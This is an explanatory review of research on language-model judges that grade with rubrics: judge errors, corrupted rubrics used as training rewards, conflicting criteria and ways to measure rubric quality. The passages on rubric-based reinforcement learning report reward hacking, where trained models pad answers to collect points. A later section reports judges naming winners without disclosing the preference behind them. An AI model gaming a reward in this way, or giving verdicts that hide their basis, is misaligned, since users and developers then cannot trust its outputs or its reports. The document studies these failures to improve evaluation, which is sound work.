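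In one paper's opening example, condensed from a real case, a user asks a coding agent to open a file and paste a secret payment key into the chat. The agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or to mention that rule. The agent refuses, but explains that its workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion requires the agent to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marks the criterion as met because the agent refused to reveal the key. The refusal was right, but the agent failed the criterion by paraphrasing the rule. The judge seems to have replaced a specific requirement with a general norm about protecting secrets.

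That one example doesn't show how common such substitutions are. When Peng and colleagues read through the errors of the strongest models, they found two main patterns. Sometimes the judge was too lenient and accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. At other times it was too strict and added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording or an explanation.

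The best judges made few errors of either kind and were about as accurate as the human annotators. Peng and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that weren't. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding records. Measured against the final labels, the annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records.

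The judges made largely different mistakes. Among three of the strongest models, errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If the criteria were causing most of the errors, the models should have failed on more of the same cases. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, but more lenient on research reports, where it accepted near-matches.

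Telling judges to apply criteria more literally has mixed effects. On a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues tested a prompt requiring outputs to satisfy each criterion explicitly and completely. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A stricter instruction corrects a judge that is too lenient but can make another reject outputs that meet the criterion.

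### Negated and incomplete rubrics

In experiments where a rubric supplies the reward for training another model, judges seem to have the opposite problem and follow the rubric completely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automated grading, reports that negated rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did less harm. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which describes the original experiment, instead gives scores of 4.3 and 8.2 for two training methods. The 2.9 may come from another version of the paper.

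The researchers damaged medical rubrics in five ways and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each version. During training, Qwen3-32B judged which criteria an answer met, and the total points for those criteria determined the reward. In the second training method, the researchers also showed the model part of the rubric while it wrote its answers, and gradually withdrew this help. The table gives the trained models' scores on 500 HealthBench conversations, judged by GPT-4.1.

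| Rubric used in training | Ordinary training | Training with rubric hints |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Original | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| High and low points swapped | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| Sign of every score flipped | 4.3 | 8.2 |

These scores measure the trained model's performance, not the judge's accuracy. The negation changed only the points, so a criterion worth +3 became worth −3. Under its prompt, the judge still had to report whether the answer met the criterion, even if the criterion described undesirable behaviour and carried negative points. A perfect judge would have produced the same harmful reward. The experiment shows how much damage a reversed rubric can do when nothing in the process can reject it, but it doesn't show that the judge failed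 to notice the reversal.

Gupta and Joshi suggest an explanation for the large gap between negated and incomplete rubrics. For a judge that simply accepts or rejects answers, they define

J = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

If a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 30% of good ones, J is 0.6. Good answers still earn more reward on average, so training still improves the model, but more slowly. Reversing the judge's verdicts makes it accept 90% of bad answers and reject 70% of good ones, so J is −0.6 and training makes the model worse. A rubric gives graded scores, so the formula is only an analogy, but it fits the results. With half the criteria missing, better answers still score higher on the remaining ones.

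Missing criteria can do more harm when they are all of one kind. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in the rubric collections it covers, 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% penalises errors or unwanted content. A model can collect most of the points by writing a long answer that mentions everything, whether or not the answer is true. Removing half the criteria at random, as in the training experiment, would leave this balance about the same.

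Sharma, Kenstler and Liu found a similar gap in *RubricRobustness* by changing the answers and keeping the rubrics. On HealthBench and WildBench, another rubric-based test, scores fell sharply when they negated sentences in an answer. But when they added irrelevant material, they often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by even 25%. Judges following an incomplete rubric would penalize padding this lightly, but the test can't show whether a judge would follow a wrong rubric, because no criteria were altered.

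A stronger judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a result from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* in which a model was trained under a strong judge, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric-free judges apparently saw faults in the trained model's answers that the rubric didn't cover. A judge that only checks listed criteria can't report such faults, even if it could recognise them.

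### Rubrics that leave the winner open

A rubric can contain only sensible criteria and still not determine which of two answers is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that have no rule for resolving conflicts between their criteria.

In one of their examples, a prompt asks for a comparison of 66 and 11. Both answers are correct, use the right format and contain a required word. Answer A is complete but too long, while answer B is concise but incomplete. The rubric has five criteria, and three of them don't separate the answers. If each criterion has a weight and the weights add up to 1, A's lead over B is

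lead = (weight of completeness) − (weight of concision)

Suppose answer A scores one point higher on completeness and answer B scores one point higher on concision. With weights of 0.3 for completeness and 0.1 for concision, A wins by 0.2. Swapping the weights makes B win by 0.2, and equal weights produce a tie. A rubric supports a verdict only if the same answer wins under every set of weights it allows. A rubric that specifies no weights allows all three of these results, so it supports neither A nor B.

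A judge that must name a winner has to add a preference of its own, for example that completeness matters more. Pan and colleagues don't object to this if the judge states the preference. They call it silent value completion when the judge names a winner without stating the preference, because the user may believe that the rubric decided the case.

To find out how often this happens, Pan and colleagues first told six judges which answer did better on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to read the answers. The prompt explicitly stated that an answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to reply that the rubric left the result undetermined. The researchers also told the judges not to invent weights for the criteria or choose the answer that did better on most of them.

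The judges, which had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, made no mistakes when one answer was better overall or when the two were equal. But on 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the judge. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. Across the six judges, 577 choices stayed the same, and all of them favored the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the prompt prohibited deciding by majority vote. Many of the other choices depended on which answer came first.

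With reasoning switched on, three judges broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicting criteria. But the rule specified exactly what to do about a conflict, and most rubrics have no such rule.

Pan and colleagues tested that situation with GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, which read the answers and marked them itself. It compared 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 judgments. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. Without any rule for trade-offs, it named one 176 times, and in 119 of those cases it gave no reason for preferring one criterion to another. Its own marks showed every time that the criteria conflicted and the rubric did not settle the choice, but it did not mention this as a reason for doubt. The two conditions also used different output formats, which could account for some of the difference.

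Even a judge that follows the rule can miss a conflict between criteria if it marks them differently from people. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of open-ended answers for which four human raters had agreed that each answer was better on at least one of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 25 of 29. In each case the judge had applied the rule correctly to its own marks, but it had marked one answer as better overall where people saw a trade-off.

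People differ in the same way. In a test without language models, Pan and colleagues replaced one rater's marks with the average of three other raters' marks, and the rule's disagreement with the first rater's overall preference rose from 0.6% to 28.8%.

### Are following and overriding the same weakness?

A single weakness could explain both kinds of error. A judge may combine its own opinion with the supplied criteria and give the criteria less weight when its opinion is stronger. It would then follow a wrong criterion when it is unsure and override a sound one when it is confident but mistaken. Lee and colleagues' finding that judges overrode absurd references more often than plausible ones fits this account. The case of the coding agent that refused to reveal a key also fits, if the judge's approval of the refusal outweighed the wording of the criterion.

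But some failures don't need this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right only about 60% of the time when the criterion stayed fixed and the answer changed, so it may simply be bad at checking criteria. Judges may also accept partial evidence because they read carelessly, especially in a coding record of nearly 50,000 tokens or in short pieces of text.

The reasoning models' results are harder to explain by a single weakness. If the same weakness made judges follow wrong references and override sound ones, a judge that stopped overriding sound references should also stop following wrong ones. GPT-5 rarely overrode any reference, so its grades matched the false ones almost perfectly. Following references more closely reduces false rejection but increases false acceptance. To reduce both, a judge has to get better at recognising which criteria are wrong, and none of these experiments shows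 that reasoning improves that ability.

Users often want a judge to follow their criteria even when it would grade differently without them. A company that grades customer-service replies against its refund policy doesn't want the judge to apply a more generous one. Facts also change after a model's training ends, and Lee and colleagues point out that correct answers can differ between regions. A judge that relies on what it learned in training instead of an updated reference will reject correct answers. For these uses, a judge should behave like GPT-5 rather than Llama-3.3-70B.

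A judge may also follow a criterion that it has noticed is wrong. A human examiner who finds a mistake in an answer key can mark by the key and report the mistake to the exam board. Lee and colleagues' judges could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", so a judge that noticed a false reference but followed it would give the same verdict as one that hadn't noticed. Since all 13 judges had identified the plausible false references as incorrect beforehand, GPT-5's high score on those cases is better evidence that it followed references it knew were wrong than that it missed the errors.

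In Pan and colleagues' controlled test, a judge could report that the rubric had not settled the case. The reasoning judges did this almost perfectly when the prompt specified when to do it. A wrong criterion is harder to report than a conflict between criteria, because the judge needs knowledge of the subject that the rubric doesn't contain.

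## How to measure the ability, and what it is worth

An experimenter has to ask the judge separately whether a rubric will help, then compare the answer with the rubric's measured effect, because a verdict alone cannot show whether the judge noticed a bad criterion.

Most benchmarks in this area do not measure whether a judge can tell a helpful rubric from a misleading one. *RubricEval* and Peng and colleagues test whether a judge applies a criterion correctly, which it can do perfectly even when the criterion rewards the wrong answer. *SoK* recommends that studies of model-written legal rubrics separately validate the rubric, the judge's application of it and the final grade, and include a judge with no rubric for comparison.

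### A test of the forecast

The test needs cases with gold labels and several rubrics for each case, some good and some bad.

1. The judge decides each case without a rubric, several times and with the answers in both orders.
2. The same judge decides each case with each rubric. The experimenter labels the rubric helpful or misleading by the sign of its utility, Δ, or neutral if Δ is close to zero.
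3. In a new session, the judge sees the case and a rubric and forecasts whether the rubric will help. It gives no verdict yet.
4. The experimenter reports the share of misleading rubrics that the judge accepted and, separately, the share of helpful ones that it rejected.

Rubrics have to be labelled helpful or misleading by their effect on the judge being tested, because the same rubric can help one judge and mislead another. Kawabata and Sugawara labelled rubrics by their effect on an untrained model, then trained a copy of that model to predict the labels. Training changes a judge, so some rubrics that misled the original may not mislead the copy. They also kept only the most helpful and the most misleading of the rubrics they sampled for each case. A judge that can tell those extremes apart may still fail to tell whether a less extreme rubric helps or misleads it.

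It also matters when the judge assesses the rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara's prompt tells the judge to work out an ideal answer and compare the two candidates before it prints its assessment, so it has probably chosen a winner by then. To get a real forecast, the experimenter has to hide the answers or stop the judge before it compares them. Running the test with the answers hidden and again with them visible would show how much the assessment depends on judging the answers.

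Researchers who study how people use AI advice face a similar problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice (false acceptance), and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice (false rejection). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two older measures: how often people switch to the adviser's answer, and how far they move towards it. Neither shows whether people were right to change their answers, so experimenters often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately.

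### Why the share of correct forecasts misleads

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, each for one district over 8 or 16 hours. He was right 96.6% of the time. A critic named Gilbert soon pointed out that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornado" every time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Finley had forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

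Rubrics that help or mislead can also be rare, as they were in Kawabata and Sugawara's first experiment. Suppose that out of 1,000 rubrics, 50 are helpful, 50 are misleading and 900 have no effect. A judge that rejects every rubric as unhelpful is right 95% of the time, even though it can't tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones. Another judge accepts 40 of the helpful rubrics, 15 of the misleading ones and 150 of the neutral ones. It is right only 82.5% of the time, but unlike the first judge, it can gain from the rubrics it accepts.

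The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure for Finley's forecasts within months. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free periods for which Finley had forecast one:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523

Peirce interpreted this as the share of forecasts that would have to come from an infallible method if the rest were random. The equivalent for rubrics is the share of helpful rubrics that the judge accepts minus the share of misleading ones it accepts. The second judge above scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, as if it judged half of the rubrics perfectly and accepted 60% of the others at random. A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

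Peirce's measure is the same as the J that Gupta and Joshi use for judges that accept or reject answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it, or the equivalent balanced accuracy, for choosing between judges. In one example, 83 of 1,000 model outputs break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 acceptable outputs, while judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues add that plain accuracy works well for preference pairs, where the labels are balanced. The same reasoning doesn't apply to forecasts about rubrics, because helpful rubrics may greatly outnumber misleading ones even when the gold labels are split evenly between the two responses in each pair.

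Balanced accuracy still treats every error within a class as equally serious. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this in studies of AI advice, because wrongly accepting advice matters little when the person's own answer was about as likely to be right as the advice. Similarly, accepting a rubric with a Δ of −0.02 is a much smaller mistake than accepting one with a Δ of −0.40. To compare such errors, an experimenter has to convert them into lost accuracy.

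### What selective use is worth

A selective judge follows the rubrics it accepts and, when it rejects one, gives the verdict it would have reached without a rubric. Let s be the share of rubrics that are helpful, and suppose for now that the rest are misleading. The judge accepts a share h of the helpful rubrics and a share f of the misleading ones. On average, following a helpful rubric raises accuracy by g points, and following a misleading one lowers it by d points.

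| Rubric and decision | Share of cases | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, accepted | s × h | +g |
| Helpful, rejected | s × (1 − h) | 0 |
| Misleading, accepted | (1 − s) × f | −d |
| Misleading, rejected | (1 − s) × (1 − f) | 0 |

Adding up the rows gives the gain over rubric-free judgment:

gain = s × h × g − (1 − s) × f × d

This assumes that, within each class, the judge is no more likely to accept a rubric on an easy case than on a hard one.

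Kawabata and Sugawara do not use this formula, but their results for the Qwen3-8B judge supply realistic values for g and d. Its rubric-free accuracy was 61.0%, g is 13.7 for high-rated rubrics, and d is 11.7 for low-rated ones. GPT-5's ratings stand in here for measured utility. The values for acceptance are invented: h = 0.8 and f = 0.3. If half the rubrics are helpful, the gain is

0.5 × 0.8 × 13.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 11.7 = 5.48 − 1.76 = 3.7 points

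The table gives the resulting accuracy for three mixes of rubrics. Perfect selection means accepting every helpful rubric and no misleading ones.

| Share of helpful rubrics | Ignore all | Follow all | Selective use | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 58.9% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.7% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 61.0% | 72.2% | 70.5% | 73.3% |

Selective use is the best of the three realistic policies only in the middle row. When 90% of the rubrics are helpful, the judge would do better to follow them all, because it rejects 25 in every 100 and 18 of those would have helped. When only 10% are helpful, it would do better to ignore them all, because it accepts 27 misleading rubrics for every 8 helpful ones. With these values of h and f, selective use beats both following all the rubrics and ignoring them all when about 24% to 75% of them are helpful.

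Even perfect selection has limited value. It scores s × g points more than ignoring every rubric and (1 − s) × d points more than following every rubric. Its advantage over the better of these two policies peaks at 6.3 points, when 46% of rubrics are helpful and the two amounts are equal. Neutral rubrics reduce the advantage further. If 900 of every 1,000 rubrics have no effect, as in the earlier example, selective use gains less than 0.4 points over judging without rubrics, and perfect selection gains 0.7.

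One part of the formula can be compared with an experiment in which Kawabata and Sugawara gave judges high- and low-rated rubrics in different proportions. The Qwen3 judge that had no training in rejecting rubrics scored about 73% when 90% of the rubrics were high-rated and 52% when 10% were, close to the 72.2% and 51.8% in the table. The fit was worse for the judge built on Tulu3-8B, which scored about 53% and 39%, compared with the calculated 56.6% and 41.5%. Both comparisons reuse the 300 cases that supplied g and d, so they test little more than whether the effects average out as expected, and they don't test h or f.

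Guo and colleagues' framework helps explain why the same judge does well in one row and badly in another. They compare the performance of a person who receives AI advice with two reference points. The first is the result of always following the advice or never following it, whichever is better. The second is the result of making the best choice in each case given the available information. They then divide the person's losses into those from following advice too often or too rarely and those from following it in the wrong cases.

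The loss from imperfect rubric selection can be divided in a similar way. With an even mix, the invented judge accepts 55 rubrics in every 100. A judge with perfect discrimination that also accepted 55 would choose all 50 helpful ones and score 67.3%. So of the 3.1 points that separate selective use from perfect selection, 2.5 come from accepting the wrong rubrics and 0.6 from accepting too many. When 90% of the rubrics are helpful, 2.1 of the 2.8 points lost come from rejecting too many. Telling the judge that most of the rubrics are good might fix that, but it would do little for a judge facing an even mix.

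Doctors use a similar formula, called "net benefit", to decide whether a diagnostic test is worthwhile. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain it in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Net benefit counts the patients a test correctly selects for treatment and subtracts the unnecessary treatments, weighted by how serious they are. They compare each test's net benefit with that of treating everyone and treating no one. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

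An experimenter can measure how much weight to give each kind of error about a rubric. The Qwen3 judge loses 13.7 points when it rejects a helpful rubric and 11.7 when it accepts a misleading one, so it should follow a rubric whenever the chance that the rubric helps is above 11.7/(13.7 + 11.7), or 46%. A probability forecast is therefore more useful than a yes or no, because a developer can set the threshold after measuring these losses.

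These losses can reverse a ranking based on balanced accuracy. Suppose Collot and colleagues' two judges assessed 83 misleading rubrics and 917 helpful ones, with the same numbers of correct and incorrect rejections. Judge A's choices would produce about 11 fewer correct verdicts in 1,000 than following every rubric, and judge B's about 4 fewer. A has the higher balanced accuracy, but B would be the better choice, and following every rubric would be better still. Collot and colleagues chose their measure for a different purpose, comparing how often models misbehave.

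### When acceptance follows the judge's own opinion

The assumption that acceptance is unrelated to difficulty will often be false. For example, a judge might accept a rubric only if it favours the answer the judge already prefers, and otherwise fall back on its own verdict. Its verdict is then the same either way, so rubrics can never change its accuracy, whatever the mix of helpful and misleading ones.

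A judge that accepts only the rubrics that agree with its own opinion may still have respectable acceptance figures. If its opinion is right 61% of the time, it accepts about 61% of the rubrics that favour the right answer and 39% of those that favour the wrong one. For an even mix of the two and the Qwen3 values of g and d, the formula predicts a gain of 1.9 points, but the true gain is zero. The judge accepts helpful rubrics only where it was already right and misleading ones only where it was already wrong, so g overstates the benefit and d overstates the damage.

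For this reason, h and f are not enough. An experimenter should also report the judge's accuracy when it uses rubrics selectively, when it follows every rubric, and when it follows none. Another useful control is to predict each label from the judge's rubric-free verdict alone, calling a rubric helpful if it favours the same answer as that verdict. If the judge's forecasts are no better than this control, they show only that the judge can compare a rubric with its own verdict.

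### Why the forecast is hard

By definition, assessing a rubric is closely tied to judging the answers. Suppose that every rubric leads to one of two verdicts, A or B, and is misleading exactly when that verdict is wrong. If a judge knows that a rubric leads to B and labels it misleading, it can infer that A is the better answer. If it labels the rubric helpful, it can infer B. The verdict it infers is therefore correct exactly when its label is correct.

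Kawabata and Sugawara's training labels fit this description. A rubric counted as helpful only if the untrained model favoured the gold answer when given the rubric, and as misleading only if the model favoured the other answer. A looser definition based on the sign of Δ makes no difference when there are only two answers. If a rubric raises the probability of B and the judge correctly classifies it as helpful, B must be the gold label.

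One published example shows why it can be hard to tell a helpful criterion from a misleading one. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two positive whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and least common multiple is 112. The correct answer is 72, from 16 and 56, but one candidate response gives 120, from 8 and 112. A model-written criterion requires the answer to identify the minimum as 72. If the model had written 120 instead, the criterion would be just as clear, specific and relevant, but it would favour the wrong response. A judge has to work out the answer to tell which version is correct.

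The invented values of h and f therefore look optimistic. With an even mix of helpful and misleading rubrics, they imply that the judge labels 75% of rubrics correctly. Under the strict definition, a judge that knew which verdict each rubric favored could follow the rubrics it accepted, choose the opposite verdict when it rejected one, and be right 75% of the time. The Qwen3 judge was right only 61.0% of the time without rubrics. Its forecasts could reach 75% accuracy only if the rubrics, or something else in the experiment, supplied information that it did not use on its own. If the forecasts did reach 75%, an experimenter would need to check whether that information came from the criteria or from something like a verdict in the rubric's opening analysis.

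Rubrics can legitimately supply such information, because checking a claim is often easier than finding it. A judge that overlooked 16 and 56 can still confirm that they have the right divisor and multiple once a rubric mentions them. It may then assess the rubric more accurately than it would have judged the answer without one. The argument shows only that, once the judge has read the rubric, a correct label and a correct verdict require the same knowledge.

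The link is also weaker when there are more than two answers. If a judge must pick the best of four and correctly detects that a rubric leads to a wrong one, any of the other three could be the best. Given the past reliability of a rubric's source, a judge can estimate whether the rubric is helpful without examining the case, but that estimate is the same for every rubric from that source.

To decide whether an official answer is correct, a judge has to work out the answer itself, just as it did in Lin's exam study when the official answer was removed. A weak judge that marks well from a correct key is therefore poorly equipped to notice when the key is wrong.

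A judge can find some faults by reading the rubric, without knowing which answer is better. *PReMISE* has three judges check whether each criterion measures a single behaviour, avoids contradictions, relies only on information available to the judge, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. One of Kawabata and Sugawara's low-rated rubrics would probably fail such a check. The task was to find the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures, and one criterion required a list of results while another penalised such a list.

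A judge can notice that contradiction without comparing the two programs. But noticing it doesn't show which program the rubric favours, and a judge that resolves the contradiction sensibly may still choose the right program.

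## Can a model spot a bad rubric by reading it

Several faults in a rubric, such as a contradiction between two criteria, are visible without knowing which answer is better. A model that reads the rubric closely might find enough of them to predict whether it will help. The direct test would be to ask a judge with no special training to label rubrics helpful or misleading, then compare its labels with the rubrics' measured effect on its verdicts. Four studies from 2026 come close, but none includes this test, so they don't measure how far such labels beat chance. They do show which faults models can find, and that those faults are only loosely related to accuracy.

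### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine kinds, called the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). Three experts wrote critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. GPT-5.2 grouped the critiques into draft categories, and the experts revised these over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of failure in new rubrics.

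| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words have no definition | The summary must be "clear" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check facts without an answer key, source or procedure | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give them |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | Ten points for being clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
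| Missing criteria | Nothing checks something the prompt asks for | The prompt wants a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The rubric is stricter than the prompt | Code must use one particular library when several would work |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | Separate points for clear writing and clarity of prose |
| Hackable | Padding earns top marks | At least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
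| Misaligned | The rubric has the wrong goal or a false assumption | A haiku must include academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor requirements outweigh essential ones | Five points for a memo's filename, one for its recommendation |

These are all flaws in the quality of a rubric, and their effect on a verdict depends on the answers being compared. For example, a rubric that requires citations in a haiku won't change the verdict if neither poem has any.

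### Recovering a known defect

To test whether these failures can be detected, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work and half for AI agents working at a command line. For every failure except miscalibrated weighting, they made a version of each rubric with half the criteria damaged, which gave 480 faulty versions. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with a quarter and with three quarters of the criteria damaged, which added 240. A program deleted criteria to create the missing-criteria failure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote criteria to create the others.

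They then computed 17 signals from each rubric, without using any answers. The most informative is the content validity ratio, which personnel psychologists have used since 1975 to check whether test items belong in a test. GPT-5.5 reads the task and invents five experts to suit it, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for an audit of emergency heart care. Playing each expert in turn, it votes on whether a criterion is essential. With five votes, the ratio is

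(votes for "essential" − 2.5) / 2.5

Five votes give +1, three give 0.2 and none gives −1. The signal is the average over all the criteria.

GPT-5.5 also sorts the criteria into five levels of relevance, from core to irrelevant, and rates how well each one serves the task's objectives. The redundancy signal is a numerical comparison of the criteria's wording, and counting the criteria requires no model. For almost all the other signals, GPT-5.5 reads the rubric and answers small questions about it, and its answers are converted into numbers.

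A simple classifier learned to identify the type of failure from how the signals differed from those for the clean version of the rubric. On tasks it had not seen, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many of its errors came from confusing similar failures, such as subjective language with ungrounded verification, or misaligned criteria with rigid ones. Treating each of these pairs as a single failure raises its accuracy to 89.4%.

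A developer with one rubric of unknown quality has no clean version to compare it with, which matters most when criteria are missing. Deletion removed 7.3 criteria per rubric on average, so the failure was visible from the count, but the remaining criteria looked sound. Without the original, a short rubric might be complete. Missing criteria accounted for about a third of the faults in Yue and colleagues' classification of wrong judgments, so a check that overlooks them would miss a common problem.

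The content validity ratio is more useful on its own. If a developer picks one clean rubric and one hackable rubric at random, the clean one has the higher ratio about 87% of the time. The figure is about 85% for rigid rubrics and 82% for misaligned ones. Repeating the scoring with three other models, from Anthropic and Google, produced drops of similar size, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5.

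This is the best evidence that a model can recognise off-target criteria from the prompt and the rubric alone. But half the criteria in these rubrics were bad, and a rubric with one bad criterion in ten would be harder to spot. The instructions for making a criterion misaligned also allowed either grading something the task didn't ask for or adding a false assumption, and the results don't separate the two. A reader can find the first problem by comparing the rubric with the prompt, but may need to work out the answer to find the second.

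Some ratings can also rise as a rubric gets worse. GPT-5.5 rated rubrics as more relevant the more pairs of criteria Claude Sonnet 4.6 merged, because each merged criterion touched more of the task. A developer who chose rubrics by average relevance would therefore favour merged criteria, which give no partial credit.

### Asking a model directly

Aich and colleagues also showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 480 half-damaged rubrics and the 60 originals, one at a time, with only the task for context. They asked it to name one of the eight failures or answer "none". It was right 56.7% of the time, and they conclude that a judge "cannot do this by inspection".

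That conclusion is too strong, because the classifier had three advantages that Claude lacked. It was trained on labelled examples, it had information about how each rubric had changed, and "sound" was not one of its possible answers. Claude recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics, so it must have named the right failure for about 61% of the damaged ones, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine options.

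The low figure for sound rubrics is a bigger problem for selective use. A developer who rejected every rubric in which Claude found a fault would discard 82% of the experts' originals. Even if Claude caught every damaged rubric, it would score only 0.18 on Peirce's measure, the share of good rubrics accepted minus the share of bad ones accepted.

Claude identified all 60 misaligned rubrics, but it also wrongly labeled about 120 others as misaligned. It never identified ungrounded verification, in which a rubric is missing its expected answers and sources. In Lin's exam study, judges became much less reliable without the official answers, which suggests that expected answers are among the most harmful things for a rubric to lose.

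However, some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. The experiment assumes that expert-written rubrics are sound, but Claude may have found real faults in some of them.

### Weights that run backwards

Aich and colleagues report a fault in the experts' rubrics. They compared the weight of each criterion with its content validity ratio and found a negative correlation in 10 of 48 rubrics, so the less essential criteria in those 10 tended to carry more points. They could not calculate a correlation for a further 12 rubrics because every criterion in them had the same ratio.

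The paper's abstract attributes the ratings to "an expert panel", but the panel was GPT-5.5 playing five experts. The people who wrote the rubrics and GPT-5.5 therefore disagreed about what mattered, and GPT-5.5 could be wrong. Five votes also allow only six different ratios, so a slightly negative correlation could arise by chance. Across all 48 rubrics, the average correlation was positive, at 0.195.

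According to the abstract, an answer can also fail what matters most and still get a good grade. The closest measurement of this is the share of points an answer keeps if it fails only the lowest-weighted essential criterion, which averaged 95%. But a rubric with 20 equally weighted essential criteria would also give 95%, so the figure may reflect long rubrics as much as badly weighted ones.

Reading the criteria can't reveal that a rubric puts too many points on inessential ones, because their wording may be perfect. When the researchers moved points from essential to inessential criteria, only one of the 17 signals changed, and it was the only one that uses the point values.

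It is uncertain how much backward weights affect verdicts. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the verdict on each one fixed, then combined those verdicts in four ways. Accuracy varied by one point for one judge and by two for another. Lu and colleagues likewise found almost no change when they gave all criteria equal weight. But these experiments compared reasonable weightings. When researchers swapped high and low points in the medical training experiment, the trained model's score fell from 52.0 to 8.4.

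### Well-formed criteria and accurate verdicts

*PReMISE* studies rubrics that are reused across many prompts, and measures both their structure and how well judges predict human preferences with them. Three judges decide by majority vote whether each criterion passes each of the five checks described earlier, which include measuring a single behaviour and making clear when it applies. A rubric's structure score is the average number of checks its criteria pass. Separately, a panel of three judges uses each rubric to choose between answers that people have already compared.

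The rubrics come from six methods. AgentEval starts from a description of the task, and the other five, including *PReMISE*'s own, extract criteria from human preferences.

| Source of rubrics | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 68.1% |
| *PReMISE*, as first extracted | 4.21 | 65.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 68.7% |
| *PReMISE*, after selection | 3.83 | 68.6% |
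| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 67.5% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 68.2% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 68.2% |

In this table, a rubric's structure does not predict how accurate judges are when they use it. AutoRule's criteria passed fewer than half as many structural checks as CritiQ's, but judges did equally well with both. The rubrics that led to the lowest accuracy had the second-best structure.

The two rows for *PReMISE* show why. The researchers first kept criteria on which paired answers often differed. Some of these, such as length, favoured the answer people preferred only about half the time. The researchers then kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points, although the structural score fell. A criterion about length can be clear, consistent and easy to apply, but its wording doesn't show whether people prefer the longer answer.

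Seven averages are not much evidence, and well-formed criteria could still do better than badly formed ones within a single source. The table also has no row for judges without a rubric, so it doesn't show which rubrics helped. One of the judges, Qwen3-32B, was less accurate with *PReMISE*'s selected rubrics than with none. Auto-Rubric has the highest accuracy in the table, but on the one dataset where the researchers checked, only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt. A rubric that rarely applies may leave the judge close to the verdict it would have reached without one, so Auto-Rubric may lead partly because it did little harm.

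### Asking for sound criteria

If a model knows what makes a criterion good, it might be able to write one when asked. Qian and colleagues tested this on 750 preference pairs from *RubricBench*, using two judges. They wanted criteria that discriminate, meaning that the two answers get different scores, and that are stable, meaning that different judges give the same answer the same score. They compared four ways of producing them:

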